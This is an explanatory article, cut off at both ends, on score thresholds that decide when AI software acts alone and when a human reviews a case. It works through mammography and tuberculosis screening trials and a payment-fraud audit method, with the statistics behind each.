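All of these results come from old records. The British readers had looked at every mammogram, not knowing that a computer would later discard most of their opinions. In real use, they would see only the referred cases, which include a higher proportion of cancers and difficult images, and might judge those cases differently. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as "purely theoretical", and only trials in live screening programmes can show what happens to patients.

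### Tuberculosis: when a referral can't help

Chest X-ray software is the most widely used application of AI in tuberculosis screening, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026). The software selects people for a laboratory test that can confirm the disease, and clinics can use it with a single cut-off and no review zone. In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening* (2026), a study in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh, everyone with a score of at least 0.65 went for sputum testing. The sputum test corrects the software's false alarms, but a patient with tuberculosis who scores 0.60 gets tested only if the usual check for symptoms leads to it.

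Dvijotham and colleagues examined whether clinics should ask a radiologist about some of the X-rays. They used records of 23,954 people from three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, with scores from five commercial products. They tuned CoDoC on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

| Product | Software alone: sensitivity / specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity / specificity |
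|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% / 65.6% | 90.5% / 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% / 62.5% | 89.3% / 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% / 67.9% | 90.6% / 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

For the first three products, according to the preprint, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% and needed a radiologist for a quarter to a third of the X-rays. Since each of these products was at least as good as the radiologists overall, the result shows that a reader who is worse on average can still be worth consulting at certain scores.

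For products 4 and 5, specificity rose but sensitivity fell by at least one percentage point. A clinic can make this kind of trade-off without a radiologist by raising the software's cut-off. To find out whether a better rule might exist, the researchers let CoDoC refer up to ten separate ranges of scores and deliberately tuned it on the test cases. Tuning this way would be invalid in a normal evaluation, but here it gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the score could achieve. For these two products, that limit was barely above the software's own performance.

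A clinic could run the same check on its own records before it pays for a review zone. But the ceiling applies only to rules that use the score alone. A rule that also used image quality or the patient's age might still identify cases where radiologists do better. Radiologists may also notice other diseases on the X-ray, which a comparison based on tuberculosis tests doesn't count.

### Reliability targets and the gray zone

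CoDoC does not guarantee any level of accuracy for its automated answers. In the invented clinic, the lowest band contains 20 of the 200 women with cancer, and the system automatically classifies all 20 as healthy because readers would have missed 18 of them and raised 250 false alarms. This may be the best policy on average, but a hospital might not want to have to justify it to the women whose cancers it missed.

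Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, start from the promise. Their Safety-Aware ROC framework, developed at Massachusetts General Hospital, takes its name from the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The hospital sets two targets. One is a minimum positive predictive value, α⁺, which is the share of people ruled in who must really have the disease. The other is a minimum negative predictive value, α⁻, the share of people ruled out who must really be healthy. A program then tries every score in the hospital's data as a threshold τ:

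- the rule-in edge is the lowest τ for which (diseased cases scoring at least τ) / (all cases scoring at least τ) ≥ α⁺;
- the rule-out edge is the highest τ for which (healthy cases scoring below τ) / (all cases scoring below τ) ≥ α⁻.

Kim and colleagues call the range of scores between the two edges the gray zone, and a person must review every case in it. A hospital with few radiologists can instead fix the size of the gray zone and one target, then calculate the best achievable value for the other target.

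These targets apply to each zone as a whole, not to every score in it. Suppose the 1,000 lowest-scoring women include 2 with cancer and the next 100 include 9. Together, 11 of the 1,100 women have cancer, so exactly 99% do not, which meets a 99% target. The software therefore clears all of them, although the last 100 have a 9% risk of cancer. The cost rule would have compared that 9% risk with the price of a review.

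Kim and colleagues also reduce the gray zone to a single number, the Gray Zone Area. It is the share of healthy cases that score at or above the rule-out edge, multiplied by the share of diseased cases that score below the rule-in edge. It can be small even when many cases need review. If 70% of healthy women score at or above the rule-out edge and 10% of cancers score below the rule-in edge, the area is 0.07, but up to about 70% of all women in ordinary screening could need a review. The percentage of cases in the gray zone, which Kim and colleagues also report, is a better guide for staffing.

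### Two products and two low-scoring cancers

The researchers compared two mammography products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. The test set had 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 with cancer and 600 without. The first product was better at ranking cases, with an AUROC of 0.928 compared with 0.882 for the second. But with the rule-out target at 100%, the second product did better, ruling out 290 cases compared with 167 for the first.

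*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* (Burns, 2026), a summary from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes the first product as less safe under the strictest requirements. This is misleading, because neither product's rule-out zone contained any cancers at this setting. The second product was more efficient, since it would have spared radiologists more work with no more observed mistakes.

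AUROC is a poor guide to this result because it depends on all the cases, while the edge of a 100% zone depends on just one. AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one cancer and one healthy case, in which the cancer has the higher score. With 400 cancers and 600 healthy cases there are 240,000 pairs, and each cancer appears in 600 of them, or 0.25%. If one cancer dropped from the highest score in the set to the lowest, AUROC would fall by at most 0.0025, but no cases would be ruled out. The figures of 167 and 290 therefore depend on where each product scored its lowest-ranked cancer.

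The size of the gray zone also depends on the shape of the whole score distribution. Kim and colleagues simulated two models that both had an AUROC of 0.960. With both targets at 100%, the first had a Gray Zone Area of 0.709 and the second 0.344, because the second model's scores for diseased and healthy cases had much shorter overlapping tails.

Neither product was better at every setting. When the researchers lowered both targets below 95%, the first product's gray zone shrank faster. The second product ruled out 290 cases. The first ruled out 127 of those, with the other 163 in its gray zone, and also ruled out 40 that the second did not. A hospital that accepted a negative result from either product would have cleared 330 of the 600 healthy cases without missing a cancer in this sample, but it would have relied on the edges of both gray zones, which are uncertain.

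### How safe is a "100% safe" zone?

The 100% describes the 400 cancers in the test set. Whether the next cancer will also score above the edge is a question about the lowest value in a sample, and the reactor engineers' formula answers it. Let x be the share of all such cancers that score below the edge. For 95% confidence,

(1 − x)^400 = 0.05,

which gives x = 0.0075. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 0.75% of cancers, or about 1 in 134, fall in the zone. The average over many test sets of this size would be 1 in 401.

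If the first product missed 0.75% of cancers in a population with the same mix of cases as the test set, it would miss about 3 cancers for every 167 healthy people it cleared. The negative predictive value of its "100%" zone could therefore be as low as 98.2%, and that of the second product's could be as low as 99.0%.

Ordinary screening is much more favourable, because cancer is rare. Suppose 500 women in 100,000 have cancer, and that both cancers and healthy cases get the same scores as in the study:

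| | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy cases ruled out in the study | 167 of 600 (27.8%) | 290 of 600 (48.3%) |
| Healthy women cleared per 100,000 screened | about 27,700 | about 48,100 |
| Women with cancer cleared, on average over test sets | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Women with cancer cleared, upper limit at 95% confidence | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The limit is the same for both products because it depends only on the number of cancers in the test. A programme would need 2,995 cancers, all scoring above the edge, to show that at most 1 cancer in 1,000 falls in the zone.

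Kim and colleagues give a 95% interval of 87 to 150 for the 123-case difference between the products. They calculated it by resampling the same 1,000 mammograms 2,000 times, with replacement. Any given cancer is missing from about 37% of these samples, so a product's edge sometimes moves up. But the edge can never move below the lowest-scoring cancer in the original data, even though the next 1,000 patients might include one that scores lower. The researchers acknowledge that these intervals may not fully reflect how unstable the edges are in the sparse tails.

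When the target is below 100%, a program that tries every score and takes the furthest one that meets the target will tend to stop just after a lucky run of healthy cases. A hospital can avoid this by choosing the edges on one set of cases and checking them on another.

The targets also mean something different where cancer is rare. In the test set, 40% of the cases were cancers. If the scores behaved the same way in a population where 0.5% of women have cancer, a rule-in zone with a positive predictive value of 95% in the test set would have a value of only about 13%. A 99% target for ruling out would be too easy to meet in that population, because a clinic could clear every woman without reading any images and be right 99.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues say that hospitals should set the edges with local data. They simulated populations with between 1% and 40% cancer, but they don't regard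 the simulations as a replacement for tests on real populations.

### When radiologists and software make the same mistakes

A cancer in the rule-out zone is an additional loss only if the radiologist would have caught it. The effect of automation therefore depends on how much the software's mistakes overlap with the radiologist's. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this overlap for software that acts at a fixed threshold before a radiologist. Most of its authors work at the FDA, but the paper doesn't represent the agency's views.

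When software only rules out, a woman gets a positive result if the software and the radiologist both flag her. Write S for the software's sensitivity, R for the radiologist's, and c for the covariance between their answers on cancers, which is positive if they tend to catch the same ones. The combined sensitivity is

S × R + c.

When software only rules in, a positive result from either is enough, and the combined sensitivity is

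S + R − S × R − c.

The covariance has opposite signs in the rule-out and rule-in formulas. If the software and the radiologist tend to miss the same cancers, a rule-out system benefits, because the cancers the software discards are mostly ones the radiologist would have missed anyway. The same overlap hurts a rule-in system, which is meant to catch cancers the radiologist misses. If S, R and c describe answers on healthy women, the same formulas give the combined false-positive rate, where lower is better.

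| Use of the software | Overlap on cancers | Overlap on healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out | helps: the software discards few cancers that the radiologist would catch | hurts: the radiologist's false alarms get past the software too |
| Rule in | hurts: the software adds few new detections | helps: the software adds few new false alarms |

Mastrianni and colleagues prove the equivalent result for whole ROC curves, under several standard models of how two scores vary together, and check their models against real mammograms. In data from Emory University in Atlanta, radiologists had a sensitivity of 76.3%, and the software had a sensitivity of 85% at a threshold that cleared half of the healthy images. If their mistakes were unrelated, the combined sensitivity would be 0.763 × 0.85, or 64.9%, but it was actually 69.7%.

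The test set had 119 images with cancer. Radiologists alone flagged about 91 of them, and would have flagged about 83 if the software had screened the images first. A forecast that assumed the software's mistakes were unrelated to the radiologists' would have predicted 77, almost doubling the apparent loss from about 8 images to 14. On the 271 images without cancer, false alarms would have fallen from about 63 to 32, close to what unrelated mistakes would produce. The correlation between the software's scores and the radiologists' assessments was 0.40 for images with cancer and 0.09 for the others, which fits this pattern.

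The overlap was greater in records from Stockholm, where the correlation was 0.67 for cancers and 0.07 for healthy women. When the software cleared half of the healthy women, the radiologist's sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 percentage points in any breast density group, and specificity rose by between 4 and 7 points. This is close to ideal for a rule-out system, because the software discarded almost nothing that the radiologist would have caught. But among women with the densest breasts, sensitivity was 51.9% with or without the software, so nearly half of the cancers diagnosed within two years were still missed. Overlap limits the harm that automation adds, but it leaves shared mistakes uncorrected, like the 117 brain bleeds that a commercial product and five other networks all missed.

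Results on a Dutch data set were similar to those for the two strongest tuberculosis products. Mastrianni and colleagues took the radiologist closest to the middle of a group of 12 and combined that radiologist with the software for ruling out, ruling in and both. Each combination did better than the radiologist alone but worse than the software alone.

The calculations assume that radiologists judge each image the same way whether or not software has already removed the easy ones. Mastrianni and colleagues consider this unlikely, because radiologists change their thresholds when disease becomes more or less common among the images they see. They therefore present their curves as a range of possible outcomes.

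### Should the edges depend on the reader?

CoDoC accounts for overlapping mistakes without needing a correlation, because its records include readers' conclusions at each score. The Safety-Aware ROC framework uses only the software's scores and the true diagnoses. Kim and colleagues did have the original radiologists' conclusions, and report that radiologists were least accurate in the strictest rule-out zone. That zone was drawn to contain only healthy cases, so all of those errors were false alarms. They present this as evidence that software could prevent unnecessary recalls, but the radiologists' accuracy did not affect where the edges were set.

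Suppose the invented clinic sets targets of 99.5% for ruling out cancer and 90% for ruling it in, and places edges only between the four bands. The lowest band qualifies for ruling out because 99.7% of the women in it are healthy, but adding the next band would lower that figure to 99.4%. In the top band only 65% of women have cancer, so no cases qualify for ruling in, and readers review all of that band. They miss 12 cancers that the software had flagged. The clinic catches 150 cancers and has 470 false alarms, compared with 162 and 500 under CoDoC's rule. It still meets both targets, because neither includes cancers that readers miss in the gray zone.

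The framework can also set the edges by assigning a value to every outcome and maximising the total, but it still gives each case in the gray zone the same value whether the reader gets it right or wrong.

CoDoC's weakness is that a few readings can move an edge a long way. In the clinic's lowest band, readers caught 2 of the 20 cancers. If they had caught 6, the advantage of referral would have been 6 × 50 − 250 = +50, and the rule would have referred the whole band, moving 7,270 women, or 71% of everyone screened, from automation to review. A hospital using CoDoC may also need different edges if it hires better radiologists or loses its best ones, whereas edges based on reliability targets stay valid as long as the patients and the software don't change.

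A hospital could combine the two rules by automating a range of scores only if the software does at least as well as its readers there and the automated answers also meet a reliability target. This seems the more sensible policy where readers are reasonably good. Where readers are poor or scarce, as in some tuberculosis programmes, a strict target could send many patients to someone who makes more mistakes than the software. In both settings, the hospital would need a separate check for unfamiliar or badly taken images.

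Updating the comparison with readers is difficult once automation begins, because readers no longer see the cases that the software decides. The clinic could send them a random 2% of those cases. But its lowest band had only 20 cancers among 10,200 women screened, so with a 2% sample it would have to screen about 510,000 women before readers had seen another 20 cancers.

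## Breast-screening trials: what happens when a score decides the next step

In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a score decided how many radiologists read each image. Unlike the CoDoC studies, the trial took place in a live screening programme. As far as its researchers know, it was the first randomized trial of AI in mammography screening.

### One reader or two

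Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give the exact cutoffs:

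- for a score from 1 to 9, one radiologist read the mammogram;
- for a score of 10, two radiologists read it;
- from 9.8 upwards on the program's continuous scale, two radiologists read it and had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm;
- if the program failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

Radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists looked at these marks only after reading the image without them.

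The software's scale was meant to place about a tenth of mammograms at each score. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 7.2% scored 10 in the trial. The share of cases on either side of a cutoff can vary even when the cutoff is set in advance, so a screening programme that plans its staffing around that share has to check it locally.

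Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The last column below uses their assumption that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, and leaves out meetings about difficult cases.

| Score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 | about 100 hours |
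| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 | about 33 minutes |

A second reader for the lowest band would have doubled those 100 hours. In the full trial, radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. This is close to the largest possible reduction, because the procedure always keeps at least one of the two readers.

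Screening also detected more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 compared with 262), with almost the same number of false alarms (772 compared with 765). Radiologists kept false alarms down partly by overruling the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with the highest risk scores, despite being instructed to recall most of them. If the software had recalled all 655 automatically, the AI group would have had about 400 recalls on top of its 1,110.

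### Interval cancers as a test of the low band

Women whose mammograms look clear don't get biopsies, so a trial's first results can't show which cancers a single reader missed. Some of these appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If having one reader instead of two check most women's mammograms caused more cancers to be missed, the number of interval cancers should rise.

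*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (93 women). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. Since the upper limit of 1.18 is just under 1.20, the AI procedure counts as non-inferior, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in *The ASCO Post*, gives the plausible range for the absolute difference as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

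A 20% margin is looser than it sounds, because many interval cancers were never visible on the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 cases from a Swiss programme and found visible signs of cancer in only 31.1% of them. Changing the number of readers can hardly affect how many cancers without visible signs are missed. If the Swedish share is similar, a 20% rise in all interval cancers would mean a rise of about 64% in those a reader could have caught.

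The result also describes whole groups of women, so better detection among those who scored 10 could mask worse detection among those who scored 1 to 9.

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

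Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement doesn't depend on the lower interval cancer rate.

By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Because the groups were large and randomly assigned, they should have had similar numbers of cancers. Some of the difference may be luck, but much of it probably consists of cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or would never have caused any trouble. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small invasive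 tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts, did not increase. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive. Later screening rounds should help to show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding early.

### Was it the routing or the reading aid?

The AI procedure changed the number of readers, added marks to some images and showed radiologists the risk score. Lång and colleagues included the scores because they expected low scores to make radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms and high scores to make them less likely to miss a cancer.

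Removing the second reader probably didn't increase detection. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The marks and visible scores therefore probably more than made up for any cancers missed through single reading, but we cannot tell from the trial how many were missed. A trial with four groups could have separated the effects by giving some women the routing without the aid and others the aid with two readers.

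Researchers may be able to learn more at lower cost by scoring the control group's mammograms now, since the program never scored them during the trial. They could then compare how many cancers radiologists found among women with scores from 1 to 7 in each group. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms to test newer software on them.

Neither approach would show whether the programme could do without a radiologist. A radiologist read every image in MASAI, so its automated share was zero. The trial supports using one radiologist instead of two for low scores, in a unit where most of the radiologists were highly experienced.

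### Germany's "normal" label and safety net

In the PRAIM study, two readers still examined every mammogram, but software influenced how they read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites. The software, made by Vara, used one model to label the least suspicious mammograms "normal" and another to flag the most suspicious. The developers set the thresholds on older data, aiming to label about 60% of examinations normal and flag 1.5%. In the study, the software labelled 56.7% normal, flagged 1.5% and left the rest unlabelled.

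A radiologist could see the "normal" label before opening the images. With the second feature, called the safety net, the radiologist first judged the mammogram without help. An alert marking the suspicious area appeared only if the radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious.

Among 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 of them and changed their assessment in 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some.

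PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and an examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software. The control group therefore had a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms, which matters a great deal because almost all the cancers were in suspicious mammograms.

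| Software's assessment | AI group: women | AI group: cancers per 1,000 | Control group: women | Control group: cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 154,891 | 0.13 | 107,164 | 0.23 |
| Not normal | 105,848 | 15.7 | 93,915 | 12.5 |
| All | 260,739 | 6.4 | 201,079 | 6.0 |

Among women whose mammograms were not labelled normal, the AI group's detection rate was 25% higher. The overall rates differed by only 8% because the AI group had more women with little chance of cancer.

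Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the software's assessment and the radiologists involved, giving the most weight to examinations about equally likely to be in either group. After adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The conclusion that AI left the recall rate about the same depends even more on the adjustment. The raw recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4), but the adjusted rate was slightly lower (37.4 compared with 38.3).

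The first row of the table is less encouraging. Among examinations that the software considered normal, radiologists found cancer about half as often in the AI group, where at least one reader used the viewer that displayed the label. The label may have made the radiologists less careful. But these rates are based on 20 and 25 cancers and are not adjusted for who the readers were, so the difference may have another cause.

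### When referral means an MRI scan

A second radiologist cannot find a cancer that doesn't show on a mammogram, but a different test might. The ScreenTrustMRI trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm offered magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to women who had very high AI scores even though radiologists had cleared their mammograms.

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a score that combines three models. They estimate a woman's risk of cancer over the next five years, how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and whether the image shows signs of cancer. The researchers set the cutoff at 1.97 because 8% of women in older data scored above it. In the trial, 6.9% of 59,354 women scored above it.

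The researchers invited 3,821 women, and 1,315 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 663 to MRI and the rest to no MRI. Of the 559 women who had the scan, 36 had cancer, a rate of 64.4 per 1,000. Ordinary Swedish screening finds about 5 per 1,000. If an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram, as the researchers assume, the cost per cancer found would be similar.

For 16 of the 36 cancers, the score for risk or hidden tumours was higher than the score for visible signs. This suggests that another radiologist looking at only the mammograms would have missed some of these cancers. Salim and colleagues planned to test this by having radiologists reread the images.

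The yield would probably fall if a programme repeated the scans, because a first round of MRI picks up cancers that have accumulated over several years. The one-third of invited women who took part may also have had a higher risk than those who declined.

The trial's main results appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening?* (Hall, 2026) reports the rate of "early detection failure" over 27 months. The term covers interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. The rate was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without, or about 3 women compared with 17, given the group sizes.

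The figure of 4.8 is hard to reconcile with the earlier report unless it excludes cancers found by MRI. Three of those 36 cancers had already spread to lymph nodes, and about a quarter had a largest tumour of at least 17 mm. Counting them as failures would narrow the gap between the groups.

Interval cancers give a cleaner comparison because they exclude cancers found by the scan. MRI reduced them by 19.4 per 1,000 women scanned, or one fewer for every 52 women. In DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, the reduction was 4.1 per 1,000, or one fewer for every 244. The AI score selected a different group, as only 17% of the women above its cutoff had extremely dense breasts.

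ScreenTrustMRI is good evidence that MRI helps high-scoring women, but everyone in the trial scored above the cutoff, so it cannot show whether 1.97 is the right cutoff. The claim that the score is better than breast density at selecting women also depends on comparing two trials in different countries.

### Leaving the lowest scores unread

To estimate what would happen if no radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms, researchers can take past studies in which radiologists read every mammogram and count the cancers found in the low band. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that did this with 30,724 examinations using tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Researchers could do the same calculation for MASAI and PRAIM.

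| Study | Examinations left unread | Screen-detected cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, scores 1 to 7 | 76% | 6 of 244 (2.5%) |
| PRAIM, labelled "normal" | 59% | 20 of 1,679 (1.2%) |
| Norwegian study | about 70% | 2.7% |

These losses look small but are uncertain. With only six cancers in the lowest MASAI band, the true share could plausibly be from 0.9% to 5.3%. The counts may also be too low, because radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM knew which mammograms the software had rated low-risk. At the control group's rate, PRAIM's AI group would have found about 36 cancers among "normal" examinations instead of 20.

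But the readings also took time and caused false alarms. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had labelled normal, about 95 for each cancer found.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, with 15.0% fewer recalls. The gain comes from using AI on the other examinations, not from leaving images unread, so a programme could get this gain while still reading everything. Skipping the "normal" examinations would reduce the gain slightly, from 17.6% to 16.7%, and save more than half of the reading.

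Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared software alone with two radiologists. The software led to 246 cancer diagnoses and the radiologists to 250. But as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the software read the images in addition to both radiologists, so this comparison does not come from a service where radiologists left some images unread either.

A programme would also have to repeat these estimates when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian data. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, so a cutoff at 10 would miss fewer of them. The share of interval cancers with that score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, so more than half of the women with these cancers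 would still have scored below 10.

Radiologists also act on information that isn't in the image. In MASAI's first analysis, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores from 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump. A programme that left low-scoring mammograms unread would need another way to follow up on those reports.

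## Payment-fraud screening: when the evidence behind a band grows old

Like a breast-screening programme, a payment company has to recheck its cutoffs when its software changes. It also has to recheck them when the software stays the same, because fraudsters keep looking for payments that get low scores. A threshold that was safe last month may therefore be unsafe today, and the company may not find out for weeks, because cardholders can take that long to notice a fraudulent purchase.

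In August 2026, researchers proposed freshness-constrained audit capacity (FCAC), a method for deciding when a fraud team has enough recent evidence to let software act alone. The evidence comes from random checks, and older checks count for less. When the checks are too few or too old, payments go to analysts, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### Approve, review or block

FCAC automatically approves low-scoring payments, automatically blocks high-scoring ones, and sends those in between for review. It separately limits the share of approved payments that are fraudulent and the share of blocked payments that are honest. In tests, the developers set the fraud limit at 2% on some data sets and 0.1% on another, and the limit on honest payments at 5%.

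The team lists up to 40 candidate thresholds for each action in advance, rather than deriving them from costs, and automates an action only where random audits support one of them. An audit is a check of a payment the software has already decided, and every payment in the region has the same chance of being audited. If no blocking threshold has enough support, the software blocks nothing, and analysts also see the payments it would otherwise have blocked.

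### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A team can't simply wait for complaints, because many frauds take days to come to light. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured delays in a real detection system. It found that 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while a large majority took up to a week or ten days. Suppose 50 of 100,000 approved payments are fraudulent and 30% of them come to light within a day. After a day, the team would see an error rate of 0.015%, when the true rate is 0.05%.

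Waiting longer helps with card payments because card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, in which the bank takes the money back from the merchant. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that this deadline limits how late a chargeback can arrive. But a fraud that the cardholder never notices still looks like an honest payment after the deadline.

Delay alone makes an error rate out of date but doesn't otherwise distort it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that selection bias appears when the chance of observing an outcome depends on the model's decision or on the outcome itself. Both happen in payments, because a blocked payment never produces a dispute and cardholders mostly dispute frauds. The company therefore can't tell from disputes whether it refused an honest customer when it blocked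 a payment.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how the payment company Stripe let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, then waited to see which were fraudulent. In his invented example, the model wants to block 100,000 of a million payments. The company releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that the model wanted to block, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

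The experiment is expensive because the company knowingly lets 4,000 frauds through. Manapat therefore recommends releasing more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Each payment released with a probability of 0.2 then counts as five payments. FCAC's guarantee requires a constant audit probability, so a team that varies it would need a different calculation.

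Audits by analysts avoid some of the delay. According to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), manual decisions usually come back within minutes or hours. But they are still judgments and can be wrong. If analysts recognise only 80% of the frauds they audit, a measured error rate of 0.1% means a true rate of 0.125%.

### How many audits does a risk limit need?

A team that finds no fraud in 500 audits hasn't shown that there is none. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the audits at a chosen confidence. If the team finds k errors in n audits, the 95% bound is the rate at which it would find k or fewer errors only 5% of the time. With no errors, this is the same calculation that gave the reactor engineers their 59 runs. For a limit of 0.1%, the team needs

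n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2,

which means 2,995 audits without a single fraud. If the audits find one fraud, the requirement rises to about 4,740, and with two it is about 6,290.

A region can fail even when its true error rate is well below the limit. If the true rate is 0.0134%, about a seventh of the limit, 2,995 audits will still contain at least one fraud about a third of the time.

Choosing among many thresholds also requires more audits. A team that tests 40 candidates and keeps the best has 40 chances to be misled by luck. It can guard against this by splitting the permitted 5% chance of being misled equally among the candidates, which leaves 0.125% for each. A candidate with no errors then needs 6,682 audits instead of 2,995, though one audit can count toward several overlapping regions.

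FCAC makes a correction of this kind. Its formula matches Clopper–Pearson when there are no errors and is somewhat more cautious when there are some. On the first test day of an e-commerce data set, the team had 6,643 usable audits of payments scoring up to 0.0373, and 85 of these payments were fraudulent, an observed error rate of 1.28%. An ordinary Clopper–Pearson calculation for one threshold would give a bound of about 1.53%, but FCAC's was 1.906%. This was still below the 2% limit, so the software could approve payments scoring up to 0.0373.

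That day it approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments and sent the other 490 to analysts. Analysts also audited 308 of the approved payments, so they checked 798 in all. The data set's labels later showed 41 frauds among the 2,777 approved payments, an error rate of 1.48%.

### Adding an allowance for age

The Clopper–Pearson bound describes the period in which the audited payments took place. To apply it to today's payments, the team has to assume something about how fast the error rate can rise. FCAC makes this assumption explicit. Write U for the upper bound from the audits, L for the largest rise per period that the team is prepared to assume, and a for the audits' average age in periods. The software may act alone if

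U + L × a ≤ the risk limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.1%, the error rate may rise by 0.005 percentage points a period, and the audits are four periods old on average. Drift could have added 0.02 points, so the audits must show a rate below 0.08%. With no errors, this takes

ln(0.05) / ln(0.9992) = 3,743.2,

or 3,744 audits. If the audits were 20 periods old, the drift allowance would use up the whole limit and no number of audits would be enough.

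A team can collect more audits by looking further back, but this makes them older. If results take d periods to arrive and the team pools W periods of audits, their average age is d + (W − 1)/2. With the same limit and drift, a delay of three periods and no errors, the numbers are:

| Periods pooled | Average age | Drift allowance (percentage points) | Audits needed | Audits needed per period |
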